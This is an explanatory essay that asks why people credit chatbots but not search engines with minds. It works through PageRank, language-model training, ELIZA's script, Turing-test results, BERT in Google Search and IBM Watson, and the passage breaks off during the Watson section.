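# Why chatbots seem intelligent and search engines do not, and whether the reasons hold up

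## The comparison, and the three reasons people give

A search engine indexes existing documents and ranks them in answer to a query. A chatbot replies in conversation. Since late 2022, most chatbots have run on a language model, a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text, which it does repeatedly to write a reply. Both kinds of program answer questions and depend on text that people wrote, but people talk about them differently. They say that ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022, "thinks" or "believes" something, and they hardly ever say this about Google Search.

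In a 2024 Freethink essay, *Why ChatGPT feels more “intelligent” than Google Search*, Philip L, who makes the YouTube channel AI Explained, points out that Google Search can do things hardly any person can. It translates passably into and out of 133 languages, does sums instantly, finds a good route between almost any two places and offers a plausible answer to nearly any question in under a second. Yet nobody speculates that the search bar will soon become an artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means an entity that can compete with a human across many domains. Many people now find it natural to say "ChatGPT believes that…", he writes, while "no one would say 'Google Search believes…'".

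He offers three reasons, and they are of different kinds.

One reason concerns whether a reader can trace an answer to its source, meaning the people or documents it came from. Google Search visibly takes its answers from web pages that people wrote. Users do not count that as knowing, however sophisticated the algorithms that find the right page. The chatbots of early 2024 mostly cited no sources, and nobody could identify the training text behind a given answer.

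Another reason is that search engines only retrieve information. Philip L argues that even if a search engine did know things, it would not be intelligent, because intelligence means spotting patterns in what one knows, drawing inferences and acting on them. He leaves open how far language models do any better. He grants that they may just imitate reasoning steps from their training data, but says "it sure feels like they are 'thinking'".

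Another reason, to which he gives at least as much weight, is that the search bar is "a portal rather than a personality". It takes users to places that hold answers, while a chatbot answers in its own voice, in one window, and never has to break the illusion by sending them elsewhere. ChatGPT's manner added to the effect. It thanked users for their questions, admitted mistakes and carried on a conversation, and its words appeared in a stream, as if someone were typing them.

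Philip L states this view clearly, but he surveyed nobody to test it, and he writes "if I am right" several times. His best evidence is that ChatGPT reached 100 million users before OpenAI upgraded it to the stronger model GPT-4, so the excitement did not depend on the extra intelligence. This gives his view some support, but ChatGPT differed from OpenAI's earlier model GPT-3 in its training as well as its display, so the timing cannot show which of the two caused the excitement. The number of users also measures interest, not what those users think they are dealing with. For example, Joseph (2025), in *Who would've thought something could replace Google*, reported that he had moved to ChatGPT and had not googled anything for weeks, but in the same column he called its imitation of human chat a gimmick.

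The word "feels" in the essay's title covers two questions. One is what causes people to attribute a mind to a program, and the other is whether that cause is evidence of a mind. Words that appear one after another may well make a reader imagine a writer, but this is not evidence of a mind, because any program can print a stored paragraph at typing speed. If one system draws conclusions and the other does not, however, that difference bears on intelligence whether or not users notice it. Following a single question, "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?", through both kinds of system helps show which of the reasons describe real differences.

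### The question in a search engine

A search engine does most of its work before anyone types a query. Programs called crawlers download web pages and follow the links on them to find more. *The anatomy of a large-scale hypertextual web search engine* (Brin and Page, 2012), a reprint of a 1998 paper by Google's two founders, describes how their prototype processed these pages. The system gave each page a number, broke it into words, and recorded the position, approximate font size and capitalisation of every occurrence of a word. It then re-sorted these records by word instead of by page to produce an inverted index, which works much like the index at the back of a book.

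Take a web of three pages. Page 1 reads "George Eliot wrote Middlemarch". Page 2 reads "Mary Ann Evans wrote Middlemarch" (George Eliot was her pen name). Page 3 reads "Middlemarch is a long novel". Part of the inverted index would look like this:

| Word | Where it occurs |
|---|---|
| eliot | page 1, position 2 |
| evans | page 2, position 3 |
| middlemarch | page 1, position 4; page 2, position 5; page 3, position 1 |
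| novel | page 3, position 5 |
| wrote | page 1, position 3; page 2, position 4 |

When the query arrives, the engine looks up each word in it. "Who" occurs on none of the pages, so this toy engine ignores it. Only pages 1 and 2 contain both "wrote" and "Middlemarch", so the engine excludes page 3.

The engine still has to put the two pages in order, and on the real web the matching pages may number in the millions. Matching words is a poor guide. Brin and Page had seen a major search engine answer the query "Bill Clinton" with a page that held a picture and a three-word insult. Their remedy was PageRank, a score that treats a link to a page as a sign of its importance and gives more weight to links from pages that are important themselves:

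PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × [PR(T1)/C(T1) + … + PR(Tn)/C(Tn)]

Here T1 to Tn are the pages that link to page A, C(T) is the number of links going out of page T, and d is a damping factor, usually 0.85. A page divides its score equally among the pages it links to. The definition is circular, since every score depends on other scores, but a computer can start with guessed scores and repeat the calculation until they barely change.

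Suppose page 1 links to page 3, page 2 links to page 1, and page 3 links to both of the others. Each page starts with a score of 1. On the first pass page 1 gets 0.15 + 0.85 × (1 + ½) = 1.425, page 2 gets 0.15 + 0.85 × ½ = 0.575, and page 3 gets 0.15 + 0.85 × 1 = 1. After enough passes the scores settle at about 1.19, 0.64 and 1.16. Page 1 therefore ranks above page 2, and the user sees "George Eliot" first.

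Brin and Page also give an intuitive reading. Imagine a surfer who clicks on links at random and now and then gets bored and jumps to a random page. A page's score reflects how often this surfer lands on it. (They write that all the scores add up to one. With the formula as they print it, the scores in this example add up to three, the number of pages, and one has to divide by three to get probabilities.)

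Nothing in the index or the scores is about authorship. If page 1 had read "Charles Dickens wrote Middlemarch" and kept its links, the toy engine would still have put it first. The user reads the line and concludes who wrote the book. The ranking also depends on people, because somebody chose to make every link in the calculation. So the point about sourcing is, if anything, understated for the Google of 1998, since people supplied both the answers and much of the evidence about which answers to prefer.

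Google Search today is far more elaborate. Google still describes it in three stages (crawling, indexing and serving results), but hundreds of factors determine relevance, including the user's location, language and device. Google's engineers have also trained some of the ranking on data instead of writing it by hand.

### The question in a language model

A language model has no list of pages to consult. Its makers first cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Then comes pretraining, in which, as *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) describes it, the network receives hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens from books, web pages, code and archives and learns to predict each next token. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) gives the standard objective. For a text x of |x| tokens, training tries to make this quantity small:

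−(1/|x|) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The term p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next, given all the tokens before it. The token adds less to the loss when this probability is higher.

Say the text so far is "Middlemarch was written by". The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. These numbers are invented for illustration:

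| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| George | 0.92 |
| Mary | 0.04 |
| a | 0.02 |
| Charles | 0.01 |
| all others together | 0.01 |

If the training text continues with "George", the penalty is −ln 0.92, or about 0.08. If it continues with "Mary", the penalty is about 3.2. After each batch of text, the training program slightly adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the average penalty. Only the weights remain when training ends, and they have no labels showing which document contributed what.

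To produce an answer, a program draws one token according to these odds, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If "Eliot" has a probability of 0.98 after "George", then about 90 answers in 100 will begin "George Eliot" (0.92 × 0.98 ≈ 0.90). About four in 100 will begin "Mary" and probably continue with "Ann Evans", which is also right. One in 100 will begin "Charles" and may well continue with "Dickens", which is wrong but will read just as fluently. *They Are Brilliant Plagiarists* traces the method back to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who generated text in this way one letter at a time. That is a fair account of the last step, but it doesn't explain how the network arrives at 0.92. Any difference between recalling and inferring would have to lie there, because either a stored phrase or a chain of reasoning could produce that number.

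Pretraining alone does not make a chatbot. It produces a base model, which continues text. A natural continuation of "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" is "Who wrote *Bleak House*?", since quiz questions come in lists. A base model writes fluently but does not consistently reply to questions, so it seems wrong to compare it to a baby that cannot yet talk, as *Who Put the I in AI?* does.

Language models learn to respond as assistants through further training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue the next-token training on a smaller set of dialogues in which a user asks and an assistant answers well. They often follow this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer people prefer, and the developers adjust the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. A variant called direct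 preference optimisation trains the language model directly on the preferred and rejected answers, without a second model.

The Olmo 3 models are useful for observing this because *Olmo 3* (2025) opens the whole process to inspection, from the data to the intermediate versions. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), two products share one base model: Olmo 3 Instruct, which gives short, direct replies, and Olmo 3 Think, a reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Both go through preference optimisation and a form of reinforcement learning in which a program can check whether the answer is right.

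The personality in a reply such as "George Eliot wrote *Middlemarch*. Would you like to know more about her?" comes from the later training, and the developers could have given the same base model a different one. Philip L says much the same when he calls ChatGPT a chatty face on GPT-3 with some fine-tuning added. He may be underestimating the fine-tuning, because later training can also change what a model is able to do. In the Olmo project, a stage of training on worked reasoning improved the Instruct model's mathematics and code without making its replies longer.

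A one-page diagram in Reiter-Haas's *Visual Guide to the Differences between ChatGPT and Google Search* compares the two routes. Indexing corresponds to training, and retrieval corresponds to inference, the engineers' term for running a trained model, which does not imply that the model draws conclusions. The search engine's route ends in a page of results, while the model's ends in an answer with a question mark where the source should be. The psychologist Gary Marcus made the same distinction in December 2022 in *Is ChatGPT Really a ‘Code Red’ for Google Search?*, published in Communications of the ACM. He wrote that traditional search engines are databases that their owners can update entry by entry, while language models are text predictors, which at that time had to be retrained to take in anything new. ChatGPT, for example, could not identify Twitter's owner that month.

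### A chatbot that searches

Engineers soon combined chatbots with search engines. A search-connected chatbot runs searches and writes its answer from the pages it finds, usually with citations. Marcus tried early examples in 2022, with mixed results. One credited him with a forecast about jobs that another speaker had made at a conference where both appeared.

OpenAI's documentation for developers describes how such a system works today. The model receives the user's question and can either answer at once or call a search tool. If it searches, the results are added to the text it predicts from. A reasoning model can then open a page, look for a phrase on it, or search again. It then writes a reply with links to some of the pages, often fewer than it consulted. The model can answer "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" from its weights, but it needs to search to answer "Who is directing the next film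 of *Middlemarch*?"

When a chatbot searches the web, the search engine may never receive the user's own words. In an example from OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, a researcher asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target a protein called CCR8. ChatGPT might search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", read the results, and then search for one particular drug by name. OpenAI also warns on that page that citations can be incomplete, outdated or wrong.

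Both halves of the 2024 contrast have shifted, because chatbots began to show their sources and Google began to hold conversations with users. OpenAI launched search in ChatGPT in October 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that Varun Shetty, OpenAI's head of media partnerships, explained the move by saying that people want answers and used to have to go "through a bunch of links" to get them. Google's *A new era for AI Search* (May 2026) reports that AI Mode, the company's chatbot-style search, has more than a billion monthly users. People can also ask a follow-up question from an AI Overview, the AI-written summary at the top of a results page, and continue the conversation in AI Mode. Bloomberg's *Google Revamps Search for AI Era, Debuts Coding Tools* (2026) linked the redesign of the search box to the longer, more complicated queries that people bring to chatbots.

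The way people talk may be changing too. On a radio programme that month, On Point's *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?*, the presenter typed a question about Supreme Court rulings into AI Mode, and her guest, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain, said, "Let's see what Google thinks." One remark proves little, and he may have meant the company. People also say that a watch thinks it is Tuesday. Still, his remark is very close to what people supposedly never say about a search engine, and he made it in response to Google's conversational form.

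### What a criterion has to do

"Mind" covers several things that can exist separately. Intelligence, in the sense that matters for the comparison, is the capacity to work out good answers or solutions across many kinds of problem, including unfamiliar ones. Agency is the capacity to pursue goals by using information to choose actions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly stricter definition, in which agents also observe the effects of their actions and use the feedback to adapt how they act. Consciousness is having experiences, such as feeling pain or seeing red. A chess program, for example, is skilled within one game and presumably feels nothing, while a newborn baby very probably feels a good deal but can't answer questions.

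People easily go from thinking a chatbot is intelligent to thinking it has experiences. Reinecke, in *Humanizing Chatbots Is Hard To Resist*, describes how Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer testing the language model LaMDA for discriminatory speech, became convinced by talking to it that it was sentient. She argues that seeing a mind in a chatbot is bound to be common. But a conversation that gives evidence of some intelligence does not automatically give evidence of experience.

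The best-known test that uses conversation to judge intelligence is the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell which is which. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, finds that people disagree about whether language models have passed the test, and that those who think they have disagree about whether passing shows intelligence.

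Any criterion for calling one system intelligent and the other not should pass two tests. It should track a real difference between the systems, not only a difference in how they look on the screen, and it should give acceptable results when applied to people and to other machines. A criterion can fail both tests and still be the real reason people talk about the two systems differently.

The reasons run into trouble on the second check. A historian who footnotes every claim is no less intelligent for showing her sources, and a pupil who knows that George Eliot wrote *Middlemarch* also got it from a source, either a teacher or a book. The pupil is recalling the answer, not inferring it, while a pocket calculator works out products that nobody stored in it, and people don't credit it with a mind. The distinction between portals and personalities has similar trouble, since a receptionist who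 spends the whole day sending visitors to other people's offices is still intelligent, and a lift that announces each floor in a friendly voice is not.

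## ELIZA: conversation with no knowledge behind it

If ChatGPT seems intelligent mainly because of its manner, a program with the same manner and very little else should seem intelligent too. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote such a program in the mid-1960s. He named it ELIZA, after the flower seller in *Pygmalion* who learns to talk like a lady. A user typed a sentence on a typewriter connected to a computer, and the computer typed a reply.

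*ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) argues that Weizenbaum built ELIZA, now often called the first chatbot, to study how people interpret, and misinterpret, what a machine types. His interest in appearances went back at least to his first paper, "How to make a computer appear intelligent" (1962), which described a simple strategy for playing a board game that gave "a wonderful illusion of spontaneity".

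ELIZA's best-known script made it imitate a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly turns patients' remarks back to them. Weizenbaum later explained that he needed a role in which ignorance would not spoil the illusion. If a psychiatrist asks a patient to tell him about the fishing fleet in San Francisco, the patient won't wonder why the psychiatrist knows nothing about it.

### How the program worked

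In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) separated the program, which matched and rearranged words, from the script, a list of keywords and rules that anyone could rewrite. He printed the therapist script in full, so a reader can trace by hand how the program replies to a line such as "My mother takes care of me", from his sample conversation.

The program reads the sentence from left to right and looks up each word in its dictionary of keywords. It swaps pronouns as it goes, so the sentence becomes "Your mother takes care of you". Keywords can have a rank, and the program tries the rules for the highest-ranked keyword, which here is "my", with a rank of 2. Ranking matters more in a sentence like "I know everybody laughed at me". Since "everybody" outranks "I", the program can reply with a question about who in particular the user is thinking of, which is better than "You say you know everybody laughed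 at you".

Next come the decomposition rules, which are templates that cut a sentence into numbered parts. The first template for "my" is (0 YOUR 0 (/FAMILY) 0). Each 0 stands for any number of words, including none, and /FAMILY stands for any word that the script tags as a family member. The template fits:

| Part | What the template asks for | What it finds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | any words | nothing |
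| 2 | "your" | your |
| 3 | any words | nothing |
| 4 | a family member | mother |
| 5 | any words | takes care of you |

A reassembly rule then builds the reply, usually from a stock phrase and one of the parts. This template has four reassembly rules, which the program uses in rotation. The user's previous remark, also about her mother, got the reply "Tell me more about your family". The next rule is "Who else in your family" followed by part 5, so the program prints "Who else in your family takes care of you".

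It's a sensible question, but the program would have treated any other words in part 5 the same way. "My mother invented the telephone" would have produced "Who else in your family invented the telephone". Under the printed script, the program also changes every "you" to "I" regardless of grammar, so "My mother takes care of you" would produce "Who else in your family takes care of I".

When a sentence contains no keyword, the program usually prints a stock remark such as "Please go on", but it can also use a reply it saved earlier. Near the start of the sample conversation, the user types that her boyfriend made her come here. The top keyword in that sentence is "my", so besides answering her, the program joins a copy of her words to a stock phrase and stores the result in a queue. Much later she types that her father is afraid of everybody, and then the single word "Bullies". That word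 matches no keyword, so the program prints the oldest reply in the queue, asking whether that has anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come here. To a reader, this looks like a therapist spotting a pattern in the men in her life.

"Who wrote *Middlemarch*" contains no keyword either, so ELIZA would print something like "I am not sure I understand you fully". (The user would have to leave out the question mark, which the computer treated as a command to delete the line.) The toy search engine also started by looking up the query's words, but it had pages to search.

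"No knowledge" is slightly too strong, because ELIZA's script contains a very small amount of knowledge that Weizenbaum put there. ELIZA answers "Everybody hates me" by asking the user to name someone, and Weizenbaum pointed out that this rule rests on a hypothesis about what people mean by "everybody". The script also records that a mother is a family member.

Researchers can now check how ELIZA worked. An original printout turned up in Weizenbaum's archives in 2021, and in *ELIZA Reanimated*, Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025) describe how they got the program running again in December 2024 on an emulated IBM 7094. Their version lacks a few features from the 1966 paper, including the list of lower-ranked keywords that the program could fall back on, but it can still hold a whole conversation.

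### How people reacted

Weizenbaum devoted one sentence of the 1966 paper to whether ELIZA fooled anyone, writing that some subjects were very hard to convince that it was not human. He did not say how many or how he had tested them, and he then asked what experimental design would make such a test rigorous.

In his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum recalls that his secretary asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with ELIZA. She had watched him work on the program for months, so she surely knew what it was. He also recalls that people accused him of spying when he suggested recording everyone's conversations with it. Retellings tend to merge the two stories, so that the secretary is outraged about the recordings. Both are anecdotes, and neither shows that anybody believed the program understood them, since people also want privacy when they write in a diary.

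Still, the stories gave a name, the ELIZA effect, to a real tendency to read understanding into a program because it converses. Weizenbaum attributed this mainly to what the user assumes. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", she assumes that he has some purpose in asking. To maintain that assumption, she credits him with background knowledge, insight and reasoning. This is usually reasonable with people, who have such knowledge, but it also makes a fallback reply from ELIZA's queue look like an insight.

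ELIZA's wording also helps it seem human. One of its templates, "I am sorry to hear you are depressed", implies a speaker who can feel sorry. In *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies*, DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues (2025) sorted 395 examples of output, mostly from recent chatbots, and found 19 types of wording that can make a system seem human.

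### Politeness to computers

In the 1990s Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves studied these reactions in experiments. They claimed that people automatically apply social rules to a machine that gives enough social cues, even though they know it is a machine. This claim is known as "computers are social actors".

Lee and Hahn (2024), in *On the relationship between mind perception and social support of chatbots*, summarise the best-known experiment. Participants used a computer and then rated its performance in a questionnaire, either on that same computer, on a different one or on paper. Those who answered on the same computer rated it more favourably, much as people soften their criticism when they speak to someone's face. Where they answered shouldn't have mattered if they treated the computer purely as a tool. Related experiments found that people apply gender stereotypes to computers.

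These results concern behaviour. A person can be polite to a machine out of habit and still sincerely say that it has no feelings to hurt.

Evelien Heyselaar repeated the original politeness experiment, which used desktop computers, and reported in Scientific Reports in 2023 that the effect no longer appeared. She suggested that it may occur only while a technology is new. Her result doesn't settle whether the effect occurs with chatbots, which give far more social cues than a desktop computer of the 1990s.

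Lee and Hahn's own experiment offers some evidence, although it did not repeat the politeness test. They had 137 people in Korea discuss a stressful event with a scripted chatbot called Allen. To make Allen seem human, they gave it a human-like picture and had it call itself "I", pause before each message and show the three dots that mean someone is typing. Afterwards the participants rated statements such as "I felt that Allen was able to think by itself" on a seven-point scale. The average was 2.9, well below the midpoint, and most participants did not say that Allen had a mind, even with all these cues. The scale mixed questions about thinking with questions about pain and fear, so they may have rated Allen's thinking higher than the average suggests.

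### ELIZA against modern models

The best measurements of ELIZA come from recent Turing tests that used it as a baseline. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had each judge exchange messages with a person and a program at the same time, then decide which was the person. The judges were 126 students and 158 people recruited online, and each game lasted up to five minutes. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) added 15-minute games with new online participants. They used GPT-5 in these games because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5.

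Some of the language models received instructions to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The others received only some background information and an instruction to convince the judge that they were human. The table shows the share of games in which the judge picked the program as the human. A judge guessing at random would do so 50% of the time.

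| Program | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMA-3.1 with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMA-3.1 without persona | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | not tested |

ELIZA lost badly to the models with a persona, but it did about as well as GPT-4o, a language model that can answer factual questions ELIZA cannot, such as who wrote *Middlemarch*. GPT-4.5 scored twice as high with the persona as without it, although it had the same weights, and so the same knowledge, in both conditions. Much of what these judges responded to was therefore something other than knowledge.

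Judges made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They mostly explained their verdicts by mentioning the style of the language or the flow of the conversation. Some chose a witness as the human because it did not know something that any AI should know, and these verdicts were among the most accurate.

ELIZA's 23% does not measure how many people fell for the ELIZA effect, since the score would have been the same if 46% of judges had guessed blindly and the rest had always been right. Many of the judges who chose ELIZA as the human did so because they thought it was too sarcastic or rude to be an AI. These judges expected an AI to be helpful, which ELIZA was not, whereas in 1966 any program that talked could surprise people.

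ELIZA's score is fairly stable. In two earlier tests, each judge talked to one partner and decided whether it was human, and judges took ELIZA for human 22% of the time in both. It narrowly beat the best version of GPT-3.5 in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) and clearly lost to GPT-4, which scored 54%, in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025).

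### How much a conversation can show

ELIZA had almost no information about the world and drew no conclusions from what users told it, yet some people responded to it as if it understood them. Since a program can give the impression of a mind with so little behind it, that impression is weak evidence that a program has knowledge or makes inferences. A modern chatbot could give the same impression and also have these abilities. ELIZA also doesn't show how much of the impression comes from the chat window. Measuring that takes experiments that keep the words the same and change only the display.

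The objection that most users never really believed ELIZA had a mind seems right. The secretary presumably knew that she was typing to a program, the people who talked to Allen gave it low marks for having a mind, and the judges in the five-minute games picked the real person over ELIZA 77% of the time. So ELIZA is poor evidence that conversation alone can convince people who stop to think that a program has a mind. But people also say "ChatGPT believes that…" without stopping to think, and a reaction that disappears on reflection may be enough to explain why they say it.

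A better objection is that a short chat with a pretend therapist is an unusually easy test. Weizenbaum agreed. He wrote that the crucial test of understanding is whether someone can draw valid conclusions from what they hear, not whether they can keep a conversation going. His example was a man who mentions that he is not married and later talks about his wife. A listener who understands might infer that he is widowed or divorced. ELIZA discards almost everything the user types. According to the printed script, its first response to a remark about "my wife" would be "Tell me more about your family". Weizenbaum (1967) argued in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* that how much understanding is enough depends on the purpose of the conversation, and a therapist who only has to keep the patient talking needs very little.

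It is unclear whether longer conversations expose ELIZA. They ought to, if only because it has four stock remarks for sentences it can't match and soon starts to repeat them. Among online participants, ELIZA won 27% of the five-minute games (20 of 73) and 17% of the 15-minute games (16 of 95), but the difference could be chance. Within the five-minute study, judges were less accurate about ELIZA in the games that lasted longer, perhaps because those who spotted it at once could end the game early.

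The judge's questions probably matter more than the length of the conversation. A judge who makes small talk and forgives odd replies could talk with ELIZA for an hour, but ELIZA would fail immediately on a question that requires combining two earlier remarks. If a program could answer such questions reliably, its answers would be equally good evidence of inference in a conversation or on a page of search results.

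## Google Search and IBM Watson: systems that find answers

Google Search was learning from data years before ChatGPT appeared, and from 2019 it used a neural network closely related to the one behind ChatGPT. The claim that a search engine only looks things up roughly fits the Google of 1998, which matched words and scored links.

Google added its first neural ranking component, RankBrain, in 2015. RankBrain learned from text which words go with which ideas. Google's example was a query about the title of the consumer at the highest level of a food chain. RankBrain could match this query to pages about apex predators, although the query didn't contain that term, and avoid pages about shoppers.

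The ranking also learned from users. In 2023 a Google vice-president testified in the US government's antitrust case about Navboost, a component that draws on about 13 months of clicks. If most people who type a query come straight back from the first result but stay on the third, the third is probably the better page, and the engine can move it up for the next person.

Clicks help most with queries that many people type. But in 2019 Google wrote, in *Understanding searches better than ever before*, that 15% of the queries it received were new to it. The engine has to generalise from other queries to handle these. Google announced in the same post that it had begun using a network called BERT for this purpose, and expected it to help with one in ten English searches in the United States.

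### One small word

The language models behind chatbots learn to predict the next word from the words before it, whereas BERT learns to fill in missing words from the words on both sides. To do this well, BERT has to represent each word differently depending on its neighbours, so that "stand" in "stand at work" differs from "stand" in "stand-alone". Engineers can then train such a network further on queries paired with good and bad results, until it scores relevant passages highly.

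Google's main example was the query "2019 brazil traveler to usa need a visa". The person asking wants to know about a Brazilian going to the United States. Suppose the engine has two pages to choose from, with these invented titles:

- "USA traveler to Brazil: do you need a visa?"
- "Entry rules for Brazilians visiting the United States"

The first title contains seven of the query's eight words, and the second contains none. An engine that counts matching words will choose the first, which is about the wrong journey. In 2019 Google's engine could already treat "usa" and "United States" as the same thing. But matching synonyms only brings the two pages' scores closer together, because both are about Brazil, the United States and travel. The word "to" shows which country is the destination, and Google admits that its older system missed this and returned results about Americans travelling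 to Brazil.

BERT lets the search engine take word order into account. It can represent "brazil traveler to usa" differently from "usa traveler to brazil", and give the higher score to the page that matches the query. It learned how the word "to" works from a huge number of sentences, as a chatbot's language model does, rather than from a rule someone wrote.

It also made mistakes that few adults would make. In an example from Google's post, BERT's best guess for the query "what state is south of Nebraska" was a community called South Nebraska, but the right answer is Kansas.

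So the claim that search only looks things up was roughly right about what Google displayed, but it was increasingly wrong about how Google chose what to display. In 2019, before Google added AI-written summaries, nearly every sentence on a results page came from a web page that somebody had written. Even featured snippets, the direct answers shown above the links, were passages taken from web pages, and BERT helped to choose those too. Users could often read the answer to a simple factual question and leave without clicking on anything, so Google was no longer purely a portal.

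However, the engine chose results using patterns that a network had found in text, and spotting patterns is part of what Philip L means by intelligence. Working out from "to" which way somebody is travelling even looks like a small inference. But in ordinary use the engine did not combine two pages to reach a conclusion that neither contained. This describes the difference between retrieving and inferring better than saying that search engines have no intelligence at all.

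Users had little chance to notice these changes, because they still typed into the same box and got the same kind of list. Google's own staff used mental language when they wrote that Search could now "grasp this nuance", but they knew how the system had changed.

### Who gets the credit for an answer

People often seem to take some of the credit for answers that a search engine supplies. The psychologists Fisher, Goddu and Keil tested this in nine experiments, published in 2015. In the basic design, one group looked up explanations online, such as how a zip works, and another group did not use the internet. Both groups then rated how well they could explain the answers to unrelated questions. The people who had searched gave themselves higher ratings.

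In their own summary, reprinted by Information Literacy Weblog (2015), the researchers report that the difference remained when they controlled for the time people spent and the content they saw, so having just read good explanations does not seem to account for it. They also rule out general overconfidence. In one experiment, the searchers even expected their brains to be more active while they answered the unrelated questions.

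The effect also appeared when the search failed. PsyBlog's *Googling Gives Illusion of Knowledge Even When The Search Reveals Nothing* describes a version of the experiment in which people had to find out why ancient Kushite history was more peaceful than Greek history. Searching made them more confident of their own knowledge even if they found no complete answer or the researchers had blocked the results. This is hard to explain if people are mistaking the internet's knowledge for their own, since the internet gave them none. Part of the effect may come from being in the middle of a search.

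*People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own* (Ward, 2021) reports eight further experiments with 1,917 participants. Some people took a general knowledge quiz with Google and others without it. According to the New Statesman, those who could use Google rated themselves as smarter and were more likely to say they had an above-average memory. They also overestimated how well they would do in a later quiz without Google.

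Another of Ward's experiments looked more directly at whether people credit themselves or the internet for an answer. Participants answered 50 questions with the help of either Google or Wikipedia. They then saw those questions again, mixed with 20 new ones, and said whether they had answered each one from their own knowledge or from the internet. PsyPost reports that the Google users made more mistakes than the Wikipedia users and more often credited their own memory with something they had found online. Ward thinks Google is so fast and easy to use that people forget it was involved, while opening an encyclopedia article is more noticeable.

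Some of Ward's participants lost track of the source of their answers within a single session and credited themselves rather than whoever wrote the page. This complicates Philip L's suggestion that people deny Google any knowledge because they can see that its answers come from other people. A search engine may seem mindless partly because users hardly notice it as a separate thing. This is a guess, since Ward did not ask his participants whether Google knew anything.

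The basic effect has reasonable support. In four experiments, *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability* (Eliseev and Marsh, 2023) again found that people who searched for explanations rated their ability to explain higher than people who read the same explanations without searching. But the review *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* cites one study that did not find the effect, and notes that books can produce it too.

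A more famous claim about Google and memory has held up less well. Sparrow, Liu and Wegner reported in Science in 2011 that hard questions make people think of computers. They used a Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a printed word and slow down if the word's meaning distracts them. After hard trivia questions, participants were slower with words such as "Google". A large project that repeated experiments from Nature and Science failed to reproduce this result in 2018, and a later replication study, *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"*, did not confirm it either. The 2011 paper also claimed that people remember less of what they expect to be able to look up again, and the failure to replicate the Stroop result does not refute that claim.

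*The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people also lose track of what came from a chatbot, even though it answers as a separate speaker. In the experiment, 184 people produced ideas and developed them in writing, sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. A week later, they were worse at identifying the source of work they had done with the chatbot, especially when the idea came from one party and the wording from the other. The experiment tested memory for the source, so it doesn't show whether people thought the chatbot understood the work.

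There is little evidence on whether people saw minds in search engines before ChatGPT. Shank and Gott (2019) come close to addressing the question in *People's self-reported encounters of Perceiving Mind in Artificial Intelligence*. In two online surveys from 2018, they asked Americans to describe an encounter in which an artificial agent seemed, for example, to plan, remember the past or express beliefs of its own. They defined "agent" broadly enough to include any computer program that does something people would call intelligent in a human.

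Shank and Gott kept 266 of the descriptions and sorted the systems in them into eight types, such as smart assistants, robots and game characters. Search engines were not a separate type, and any that came up would be under "software" or "other", so the published averages cannot show how people rated them. On a scale from 1 to 5, the systems people described averaged 3.3 and 3.4 for "can plan actions" in the two surveys, but only 1.7 and 2.3 for "has beliefs". People had picked these encounters because the system seemed to have some part of a mind, so the average belief score for everyday software was probably lower still.

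### How Watson chose an answer

IBM's Watson also found its answers in text that people had written, but it had a name, a synthetic voice and two human opponents. In February 2011 it played the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* against Ken Jennings, who had won 74 games in a row, and Brad Rutter, who had won more money on the show than anyone else. *Jeopardy, IBM, and Wolfram|Alpha* (Wolfram, 2011) traced Watson's method to information retrieval, the field that search engines come from.

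In *Jeopardy!* the host reads a clue, and the first player to press a buzzer may respond. Players must phrase the response as a question, such as "What is castling?" A wrong response costs money, so players need to judge within a few seconds whether an answer is good enough to risk.

*Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) explains how the system did this. Before the match, its developers gave it a library of encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and literary works, expanded with text from the web. Watson had no internet connection while it played.

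One sample clue, in a category about chess, describes a manoeuvre from the 1500s that speeds up the game and involves two pieces of the same colour. Watson began with question analysis. It parsed the sentence and picked out the word that gives the type of answer, "maneuver", and the phrase that the answer should replace, "this maneuver".

Next, Watson ran several text searches on its library and extracted several hundred possible answers from the results, such as article titles and names in passages. The team tuned the search until the right answer was among the top 250 for about 85% of clues. Watson could not get the other 15% right, because no later step could add an answer that the search had missed.

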